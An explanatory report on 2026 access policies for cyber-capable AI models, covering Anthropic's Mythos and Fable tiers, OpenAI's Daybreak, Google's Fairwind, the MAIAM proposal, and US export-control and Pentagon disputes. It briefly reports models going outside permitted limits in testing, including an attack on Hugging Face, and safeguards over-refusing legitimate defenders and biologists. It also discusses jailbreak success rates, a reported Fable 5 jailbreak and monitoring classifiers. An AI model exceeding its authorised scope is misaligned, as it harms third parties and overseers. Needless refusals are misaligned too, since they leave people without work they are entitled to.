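Ownership of the code seems to explain much of the difference in speed. In three weeks, customers of a separate Anthropic product used a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to fix more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code, which they could change without waiting for a volunteer. A head start therefore helps companies with engineers on staff the most, and does little for shared software unless someone also pays for maintainers' time.

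### Whether the capability stayed contained

Two weeks after the launch, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos Preview on launch day. According to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), they were members of a private online forum who used the model regularly afterwards, though not for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) adds that one of them was a contractor for Anthropic. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through an outside supplier's systems.

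The report shows that choosing 50 trustworthy organisations was not enough to control access to the model, because people could also reach it through Anthropic's suppliers. It does not show that anyone copied the weights or used the model in an attack. The group apparently did no damage with the model, but that was due to luck rather than the programme's design.

Even perfect secrecy would only have delayed the spread, since other developers were building similar models. In June, Anthropic expected many of them to have such models within 6 to 12 months. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by about eight months, which means they would catch up in early December 2026, counting from the launch of Glasswing. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that according to most assessments, China either already has such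 models or will develop them in slightly less than a year. If these estimates are even roughly right, the head start will end before the open-source backlog is cleared.

### Telling defenders from attackers

Anthropic mostly avoided this problem by choosing well-known organisations. It's easy to establish that Apple maintains its own software and wants it to be secure. It's harder to verify the intentions of an independent researcher looking for flaws in someone else's software, since a criminal can write the same request and invent the same reasons. Choosing by reputation was feasible for 50 organisations and perhaps for 200, but Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, and it can't know them all.

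Developers also need to monitor what users do after admission, because checking who they are doesn't show how they will use the model. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which had access to Mythos Preview, both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. Reports of its access do not reveal which of these it used the model for. An agency with both roles may gain more from keeping a flaw secret than from having it repaired. An employee of a partner company can also misuse access that the company obtained honestly.

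### The dispute over 70 more organisations

Before the June expansion, Anthropic had planned a smaller one, from about 50 organisations to about 120. The Wall Street Journal reported on 29 April that the White House opposed it, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). One reason the administration gave was a fear of misuse, which the reported unauthorised access had made more pressing, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The other was that Anthropic might lack the computing power to serve 120 organisations without reducing the government's own use of the model.

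The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* summarises the Journal's account of that second worry. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, and other officials believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. Capacity from Anthropic's new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom would take time to arrive. An Anthropic spokesperson disputed this in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), saying that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was discussing with the government how to bring in more participants.

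The two objections call for different remedies. Anthropic can reduce the risk of misuse by imposing stricter security conditions or admitting fewer organisations. Stricter security would not relieve a shortage of hardware, because even a perfectly secure hospital supplier would be using capacity that the NSA wanted.

Suppose, with invented figures, that Anthropic can run 1,000 large scans a day. The government uses 200 and 50 partners use 12 each, for a total of 800. Another 70 partners with the same needs would bring demand to 1,640. If Anthropic cut everyone's use by the same proportion, the government would get about 122 scans instead of 200. To keep the government at 200, Anthropic would have to cut the partners' use further or turn some partners away. With capacity for 2,000 scans, Anthropic could meet all of this demand.

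So the dispute was about priority among users who could all claim to be defenders. A policy of putting defenders first doesn't determine whether an intelligence agency comes before a power company. Anthropic wanted to spread access across more of the economy, while the White House wanted to make sure new users did not displace the government. The White House asked for this priority even though the Pentagon was in a separate dispute with Anthropic and had labelled it a supply chain risk.

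Neither side published capacity figures to support its claim. Anthropic had a commercial reason to say that it could serve everyone, and The Next Web reports that it was considering raising money partly to secure enough infrastructure to run Mythos at scale. On 2 June, Anthropic decided to admit about 150 organisations, more than twice the number in dispute. This suggests that capacity was not a firm limit by then, although Anthropic may have added hardware or restricted each partner's usage.

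Anthropic said it had worked closely with the US government, among others, in the weeks before that decision. The reports of the April objection mention no formal order, so the administration seems to have held up the expansion through pressure alone. The public delay lasted almost five weeks. If AI had been developing at ten times its 2024 pace, the excluded organisations would have missed the equivalent of about 11 months of progress at the 2024 pace. They had nowhere to contest the delay, because the negotiation was between Anthropic and the White House.

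### The complaint that large American firms came first

Ee and Kraprayoon supported giving defenders a head start but criticised the first group of users as "heavily weighted toward large U.S. firms". Hospitals, utilities and port authorities often run old systems with few security staff, and they can't simply start using a powerful model. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide which of these organisations need help first, pay for tools suited to them, and send engineers to install those tools. In *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt likewise call Glasswing important but limited in scope and want the federal government to take the lead.

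Other critics worried more about the concentration of power. Tech Policy Press objected that Anthropic had turned to a handpicked group of mostly Big Tech companies. ProMarket warned that a defensive coalition of such firms could become a front for an illegal cartel. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* makes a similar case in its title. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) extends the complaint to access abroad, reporting that, apart from a few British and European bodies, the rest of the world had no access to these capabilities.

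Anthropic explained that it chose its first partners because they maintain software the internet depends on, so repairs to their code reduce the risk for billions of people who never use Mythos Preview. In June it added partners from industries that were poorly represented in the first group, such as water and healthcare, and promised to extend the programme much further abroad. According to Tech Brew, it also loosened its confidentiality rules so that partners could share findings with security teams elsewhere and with the public.

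Anthropic's choice of first users makes sense as a decision about whom to protect first, because a repair to Windows or Linux helps a small hospital more than access to a model that nobody there has time to run. It does less to address the worry about competition. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and both could learn to work with the model months before a smaller rival could. Google and Microsoft also develop their own AI. Sharing a list of repaired flaws doesn't give competitors the partners' early experience with the model. That experience was a real advantage, but nothing on record shows that the partners coordinated against competitors, so a cartel is only a possibility to watch for.

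Organisations outside the programme had alternatives. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate Anthropic scheme, and others could use public Claude models, which find many flaws but not the most sophisticated ones. OpenAI offered its own cyber models to verified defenders, under a policy of distributing them more broadly with graduated safeguards. On 6 October, six months after the launch, Anthropic announced that Glasswing members would move into one tier of an expanded programme to which qualifying security teams could apply.

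## How OpenAI and Anthropic offer one model at several levels of access

Anthropic could vet the first users of Mythos Preview individually because there were only about 50. In June 2026 it began offering one model in two versions. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5, but only users the company had approved could get Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. OpenAI and Google run similar schemes. These schemes restrict what people without special approval may ask of a model, but still let them use it for most work.

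### What changes between levels

The underlying model can stay the same because many of its safeguards are separate programs. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes AI systems called classifiers that check requests to Fable 5 for possible misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They also check for distillation, which is collecting a model's answers to train a competing one. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and Anthropic tells the user. At launch this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. In the rest, Fable 5 worked practically as well as Mythos 5.

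Developers also train the model to refuse some requests. OpenAI combines trained refusals with classifiers and later reviews of suspicious activity, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The model refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk, so two members of the public can get different answers to the same question. For higher-risk accounts, monitoring also covers more of the user's past conversations.

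Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, so that it can recognise attacks spread over many requests. It promises not to train models on this data and to delete it after the 30 days in almost all cases. A law firm or hospital that can't let an outside company store its records for a month can't use either version, even if its work is harmless.

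Identity checks become stricter as the other safeguards loosen. OpenAI verifies the identities of applicants to its cyber programme, Daybreak, and asks what they intend to do. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*, it planned to require individual members to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device, from September. With this requirement, a stolen password alone isn't enough to log in.

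### Fable and Mythos from June to October

On 9 June, every organisation that had Mythos Preview, including the Glasswing partners, could switch to Mythos 5 without applying again. Anthropic removed the cyber safeguards for them. It planned a separate programme for a small number of life scientists, who would get the model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards. Anthropic had no general application procedure at launch, but it planned one for security organisations. Three days later, a US government order interrupted access to both models.

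The restrictions affected biologists without approval the most. Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, including harmless ones, because it preferred to release Fable 5 early with overly broad safeguards. One test gave it some reason for caution. Models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapy, and Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

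On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which were again one model with two levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1's safeguards would intervene 85 per cent less often on medical and biological questions, and some users would see about 60 per cent fewer cyber interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Ordinary customers, whom Anthropic had not approved, could therefore do more with the model. The percentages alone don't show whether the classifiers had become better at recognising harmless requests or just more lenient.

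TechSpot reported that Mythos 5.1 went to approved organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences. According to tbreak, Anthropic initially limited it to certain US organisations, so a hospital supplier outside the US could buy Fable 5.1 but had to wait for Mythos 5.1. Under the expanded programme of 6 October, qualifying security teams could apply for access themselves.

### Astra and the two levels of Daybreak

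OpenAI had a similar problem with over-cautious safeguards. Frontier models often refused requests from many defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). On 10 August OpenAI divided Daybreak into two levels. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models with fewer refusals, for work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Daybreak Red is for penetration testing and similar work, and includes models OpenAI trained specially for those tasks.

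Blue approval made almost no difference when OpenAI tested the levels with requests for advanced work, such as combining several flaws into an attack or getting around a login. Shivam reports in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* that GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5 per cent of the requests with standard safeguards and 2 per cent through Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of the same model trained for security work, completed 95 per cent. Blue may still help with easier defensive tasks, which the test didn't cover.

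GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI had concluded that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. This made it OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. The company planned a broad release with standard safeguards but limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. The group included the US government and companies already in OpenAI's trusted access programme, though OpenAI declined to name the organisations, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said that Daybreak Blue would follow once it was confident that the safeguards helped defenders without adding too much risk.

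By 30 November, most of the wider access had come through Red instead. OpenAI listed these terms for its newer models:

| Model | Without Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
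| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Adults, companies and governments can apply for Blue, but only organisations can apply for Red. An independent researcher with Blue approval therefore had the same Astra as any other customer three months after OpenAI announced that Blue would follow. Even in an approved organisation, an administrator must switch Daybreak on for particular staff or projects. Members may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and they can't pass their access on to customers.

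GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra trained for finding and testing flaws. OpenAI released it on 5 November to selected Red customers and planned to include all of them within weeks, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco were among the early users. On the same day, OpenAI opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to every Red customer, according to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*. The older model had taken about 12 weeks to reach all of them.

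### The two weeks before Gemini 4 Argon's release

Google's restricted period was much shorter. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and gave it first to selected members of its Fairwind Program for cyber defenders. The programme already had more than 650 partners, according to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets terms much like Daybreak's. Google checks applicants' security history and ethical record, and admitted organisations may give the special cyber models only to their internal security teams.

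On 13 October Google opened Argon to paying developers and businesses and to subscribers of its Pro and Ultra plans. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* points out that people who used Gemini for free still couldn't get it. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, described the model as "now available for everyone", though.

Thirteen days is less than the average repair time for a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, so defenders got only a small head start. Google had also said it would use the early testers' feedback to strengthen Argon's safeguards, according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*. Two weeks may be enough for some of that work. The public version refuses to help with attacks, so defenders keep part of their advantage as long as attackers can't get around the refusals.

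### More users and more ways to fail

Offering a model at several levels of access lets far more people benefit than limiting it to a short list of organisations. An accountant or a programmer can use nearly all of a frontier model's abilities without applying for access. OpenAI says that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. The drawback is that millions of strangers use the dangerous model itself, and only the safeguards keep them from its most harmful abilities.

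Those safeguards are good but not perfect. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for prohibited cyber help, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose an attacker has an 8.5 per cent chance with each new trick, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of ten works is

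1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59

The real chance should be lower, because when one trick fails, similar ones tend to fail too. The calculation also covers only the model's own refusals, while OpenAI's classifiers can block an answer or, after a few attempts, flag the account. It shows why developers don't rely on refusals alone.

Anthropic looked for a universal jailbreak, one that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards. An outside contest produced none in more than 1,000 hours of testing, but Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one during a brief initial test. Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent all such jailbreaks and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely.

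Vetting can fail too, and it becomes harder as more individuals apply. As an invented example, suppose 100,000 people apply for a less restricted model and 100 of them are criminals. If the checks catch 95 per cent of the criminals and wrongly reject 2 per cent of everyone else, they will admit five criminals and turn away about 2,000 honest applicants. Stricter checks would keep out more criminals but also more defenders, especially those without a well-known employer to vouch for them.

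Some security researchers think the restrictions already go too far. They told TechCrunch, according to a summary in The Vanguard USA, that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Their complaint is stronger for work that open-weight models can already do than for skills that only Astra and its closest rivals have, since attackers can't yet get those skills from an open-weight model.

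A model with fewer refusals can cause harm even when its user is honest. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI was testing them with reduced cyber refusals, and no customer had asked them to break in. OpenAI's models have since improved. In graded tests without deployment safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went outside its permitted limits in 0.07 per cent of runs, compared with 5.51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Cyber. At that rate, a million GPT-6 Cyber runs would still include about 700 violations.

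### The Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model

In 2026 each developer designed its own levels. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes a common scheme that public bodies would run. Access to an AI system would become narrower and more conditional as the system's capability, autonomy and potential for harm rise. Good evidence of safety could widen access again, within limits.

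Tier 1, "AI for Learning", is for students, teachers and the general public. Its models are deliberately less capable, and anyone may use them anonymously or download their weights. Tier 2, "AI for Exploration", gives researchers and businesses stronger models, with registration, identity checks and monitoring for the more capable ones. Tier 3, "Full-Scale Frontier AI", contains models at or near the frontier. Only vetted organisations may use them, and only for approved purposes. Every use is recorded, and the weights may not be published.

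The model assigns each system a provisional tier on four scales: capability (*C*), autonomy (*A*), the consequences of failure in its field (*D*), and its intended use and safety record (*S*). The highest of the four results decides:

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

A moderately capable program might count as Tier 2 for capability. If it can also acquire computing power and start copies of itself, it is Tier 3 for autonomy and Tier 3 overall, even if it is called an educational product.

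A second rule limits how broad access may be. If *X* is the breadth of access, from 0 for none to 1 for unrestricted downloads, then

X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

The ceiling *B* can't rise when capability, autonomy or possible harm increases, and can't fall when demonstrated safety improves. It reaches zero at a maximum permitted capability, where nobody may use the system. Toh and Jain don't give *B* any numerical values, so two regulators could follow the rule and still disagree completely about how many people should have Astra.

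This scheme would probably restrict the models of 2026 more than the companies did. Fable 5, Astra and Argon are frontier models, so they would belong in Tier 3, where a good safety record improves the terms of access but doesn't open the model to the public. A regulator could instead put Fable 5 in Tier 2, on the grounds that its classifiers make it a less capable system than Mythos 5. The tier depends on whether the regulator rates the model alone or together with its safeguards, and the paper's definitions allow either.

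The case for rating the model alone is that safeguards can fail. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from an open-weight Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing power. That is good evidence against publishing frontier weights, but it is less relevant to Fable 5, which runs on computers that Anthropic controls and can switch off. Toh and Jain also concede that restricting access to frontier models concentrates capability in fewer hands.

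### Moving a model to a lower tier during a takeoff

Describing Tier 3 as "at or near the frontier" causes problems when the frontier moves quickly. Suppose a regulator keeps a model in Tier 3 until it is six months of progress behind the best one, measured at the 2024 pace. A new model would stay there for six months at that pace, but in a takeoff ten times as fast, it would qualify for Tier 2 after about 18 days. If the regulator needed three months to review it, the frontier would advance by 30 months' worth of progress during the review.

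A quick reclassification could be worse than a slow one. The old model would be weaker than the newest one, but it would be just as good at breaking into a hospital's network as it was 18 days earlier, and the hospital would hardly have had time to install any security patches.

The formula for assigning tiers avoids this mistake, because tests of dangerous abilities count most at the border between Tiers 2 and 3. Under fixed test thresholds, a model that can carry out serious attacks stays in Tier 3 however old it is. But the public's best model then stops improving at the threshold, while vetted organisations get better ones every few weeks. If progress ran at ten times the 2024 pace, the gap would grow in one year by about as much as it would in ten years at the 2024 pace. Toh and Jain's system would protect the public from misuse but leave it much weaker relative to the organisations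 in Tier 3.

A better test could be based on OpenAI's definition of Critical, which depends on whether a model can break into "hardened" (well-protected) systems. A model could therefore drop below the threshold once defenders had fixed enough of the flaws it can find. A regulator could test the old model against current software every month and lower its tier, allowing wider access, when its attacks stopped working. This wouldn't help with biological risks, because software updates can't protect people from viruses that cause disease.

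In 2026 the developers did the reclassifying themselves, sometimes in consultation with the US government. Anthropic took only nine weeks to go from restricting Mythos Preview to selling Fable 5. The developers also had a commercial interest in the result. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards sales to cyber defenders as a critical source of revenue. Toh and Jain propose that independent evaluators, such as national AI safety institutes, make the decision instead, and that an international standards body publish common criteria. These evaluators would have less reason to favour sales, but they would need enough staff and computing power to keep up with every developer.

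Excluded users have little recourse under any of these arrangements. OpenAI invites Daybreak members to contact support if the model blocks a clearly defensive request, but its terms describe no appeal for rejected applicants. Google promises a reply only to partners who meet its criteria. Toh and Jain also include no appeal procedure for a developer that disputes its model's tier or a user who can't get into Tier 3. A regulator could give each classification an expiry date, so that a restriction would end unless someone renewed it with new evidence. That would protect users from forgotten restrictions, but an overworked regulator might release a dangerous model by missing a deadline.

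## How the US government cut off and demanded access to Anthropic's models

A government can overrule a domestic developer's decisions about who uses its models. The US government did this to Anthropic on 12 June 2026, when it barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release. In February, the Pentagon had demanded to use Claude for purposes that Anthropic had ruled out.

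### The order of 12 June

The order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to a foreign person anywhere in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restriction.

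Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, American or not. Its other models stayed available, so a company that had built Fable 5 into its software could switch to Claude Opus 4.8. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, according to Fortune (2026), and two weeks of talks followed. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of organisations and their foreign employees. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) adds that the permission covered major US firms and government agencies,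 and that Anthropic's foreign staff regained access.

Lutnick wrote that he had considered the risk of diversion, which is the risk that a model might reach someone it was not intended for. Anthropic promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), but Lutnick did not specify what this involved. Before the order, Anthropic had chosen the users of Mythos 5 itself. Now an organisation also had to be on a government list. On the same day, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners.

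Fable 5 took longer to return. By 17 July, S&P Global (2026) was describing the controls on both models as temporary. In September, Anthropic released Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1. The promise about standards and releases probably applied to Fable 5 too, because it referred to the models in the plural.

### How a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

Export controls also apply to people inside the United States. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country, known as a deemed export. The regulations don't normally count permanent residents as foreign persons, so an engineer with a green card may have kept access to Mythos 5 while a colleague on a work visa lost it.

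Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends to tell a single company that it needs a licence. Just Security notes that the department has often sent such letters to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China. To restrict Anthropic, Lutnick cited laws on civilian technology that a hostile military could use for intelligence, but the restriction covered every foreigner, including those from allied countries.

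Exporting a chip means shipping it abroad, but the weights of Fable 5 stayed where they were. According to the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether an AI company exports anything when a foreigner sends a request and gets an answer. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that Lutnick stretched laws about transferring technology to cover using it. In the government's favour, a foreign spy who can use a model freely gains much of what a copy of the weights would provide. But if every answer is an export, it is hard to say why the rule wouldn't also cover any online service that gives good technical advice.

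The order did not forbid Anthropic from serving Americans, but Anthropic said it had to disable the models for everyone to be sure of complying. A home address doesn't reveal a customer's nationality, and many requests come from software rather than a logged-in person. Greenberg Traurig points out that a company's internal tools and AI agents may pass requests to a model on behalf of any employee. Anthropic would therefore have had to know the nationalities of its customers and their employees.

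Suppose Anthropic had kept serving only those American businesses that employed no foreigners. If one worker in 20 is a foreign national and a company has 50 employees, the chance that none of them is foreign is

0.95^50 ≈ 0.08

About 92 per cent of such companies would lose the model. This estimate unrealistically assumes that foreign workers are spread evenly, but most large companies would employ some. A business could instead check each employee's nationality and block only the foreign ones, but it couldn't set up those checks on a Friday evening.

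### The reported weakness in Fable 5's safeguards

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company believed the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. Officials had given Anthropic only verbal evidence. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which the method identified a few minor, already known software flaws, and found that other public models could identify them without a jailbreak. It named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as one model with the same level of ability. No jailbreak reported to Anthropic gave users the special abilities of Mythos 5.

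Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the weakness, and the government did not publish evidence that would let anyone check how serious it was. Officials had a reason to take later reports seriously because the AI Security Institute had made early progress towards a universal jailbreak, although Anthropic said that no tester had completed one. Expert criticism in the weeks after the order was mostly about the legal basis and the process, so it doesn't settle how serious the weakness was.

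Mythos 5 came back first, even though its approved security users could use it without cyber safeguards. This suggests that the government worried less about what the model could do than about anonymous users who might get past the safeguards on the public version. Limiting access to known users addresses that worry, but no developer could promise that nobody will ever find another jailbreak. Anthropic warned that if the government recalled every model with a weakness like this one, developers would have to stop releasing frontier models.

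Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The June order had few of these qualities. S&P Global reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a congressional letter dated 18 June, called the order a significant new use of these powers and raised questions about its effect on American competitiveness.

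Anthropic would have had a hard time in court because Congress exempted export-control decisions from the ordinary rules that let judges overturn an agency's decision as arbitrary. That left mainly constitutional arguments. The company negotiated instead and had part of its service back after 14 days.

### The two uses that Anthropic refused

The Pentagon was already a customer when its dispute with Anthropic began. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations.

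In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its remaining restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two, its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also thought AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated, so "lawful" was too weak a limit.

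Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the military could not give a supplier a veto over its operations. This is a serious argument, since voters can replace a government but not Anthropic's managers. It is a weaker objection to these particular restrictions, which existed only in the contract and which Anthropic had no way to enforce. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's requests, and it could not change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

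On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of its models. He said he would designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products someone might sabotage or tamper with. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for some agencies. About an hour later, Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

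### Two designations, two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
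| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August | The Pentagon won by two votes to one on 25 September |
| Main reason | The Pentagon punished criticism, and the law concerns sabotage by adversaries | The law covers a supplier's control over its product, whatever the motive |
| Effect | A permanent injunction against the designation | The Pentagon may remove Claude and keep contractors from using it in work for the department |

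In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memorandum that relied partly on Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She concluded that the government had punished the company for its speech and denied it a hearing. The Pentagon's behaviour also weakened its claim that it feared sabotage. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, a senior official wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, and in April the government was discussing how to use Mythos Preview. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal, but the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* found no further action in that case.

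The judges in Washington said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions but were applying a different law, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They accepted that Anthropic probably had noble intentions, but ruled against the company because it trains Claude to refuse some tasks and could train it to refuse others that the Pentagon considers necessary. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with an installed model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judges considered it enough to justify the label that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

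They are right that whoever trains the next model decides what it will refuse, but this is true of every developer, and the safeguards described in the last section include trained refusals. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor, as The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports. Adding a safeguard to protect the public can now give the Pentagon grounds to exclude a developer.

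Anthropic filed that request on 13 October. The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second designation remains in force until the court decides otherwise, but it does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude.

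The Pentagon has meanwhile been replacing Claude. It had moved at least two thirds of its AI work to other models by mid-June, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the classified work would soon follow. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon can choose not to buy from it again.

### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

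At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth also warned that, as an alternative to the designation, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it provide Claude without the restrictions, according to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. Lin noted that the government did not dispute Heck's account. Lin also pointed out that the two measures were contradictory, since the Pentagon could hardly need Claude that badly and also fear it as a tool of sabotage.

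The 1950 act lets the government attach a priority rating to an order. A company that normally supplies the product must accept the order, and must fill it before unrated ones if it can't deliver everything on time. Orders rated DX, for the most urgent programmes, go ahead of those rated DO. The company passes the rating on to its own suppliers, so a developer could require priority from the owner of its data centre. Deliberately refusing is a crime, but the act protects a company that obeys from lawsuits by customers whose orders are delayed.

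As a hypothetical example, if a developer can process 1,000 large jobs a day and its customers have ordered 900, a rated order for 400 more leaves room for only 600 of the customers' jobs, a third fewer than they ordered. When the White House objected to more partners for Mythos Preview in April, it wanted much the same protection for the government's own use, but asked for it informally.

An order for more capacity on a model the company already sells fits the act most easily, because the act covers services as well as goods. The government's power to demand the model on different terms is less clear. The regulations normally let a supplier reject an order from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The Pentagon could answer that Anthropic had already rewritten the policy for military customers, so the policy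 was not a regular term, and that removing two promises from a contract requires no engineering.

Forcing a developer to change the model would be harder still. Anthropic told the court that it cannot patch Claude like ordinary software and has to train a replacement. A supplier can normally reject an order for something it doesn't make, which might include a version of Claude trained to do what the current one refuses to do. But the Commerce Department can override these exceptions, and the act gives the President broad power to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Anthropic might also argue that the Constitution protects its choices about Claude's output and behaviour. Lin's ruling on retaliation doesn't settle that question. None of these arguments was tested in court in the February dispute, because the Pentagon chose the designation over the act.

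### What the government can demand as a customer

The Pentagon's ordinary purchasing rules may affect more developers than the act does. On 9 January, Hegseth instructed his department to include terms allowing "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services. A developer that insisted on restrictions like Anthropic's would lose the contract.

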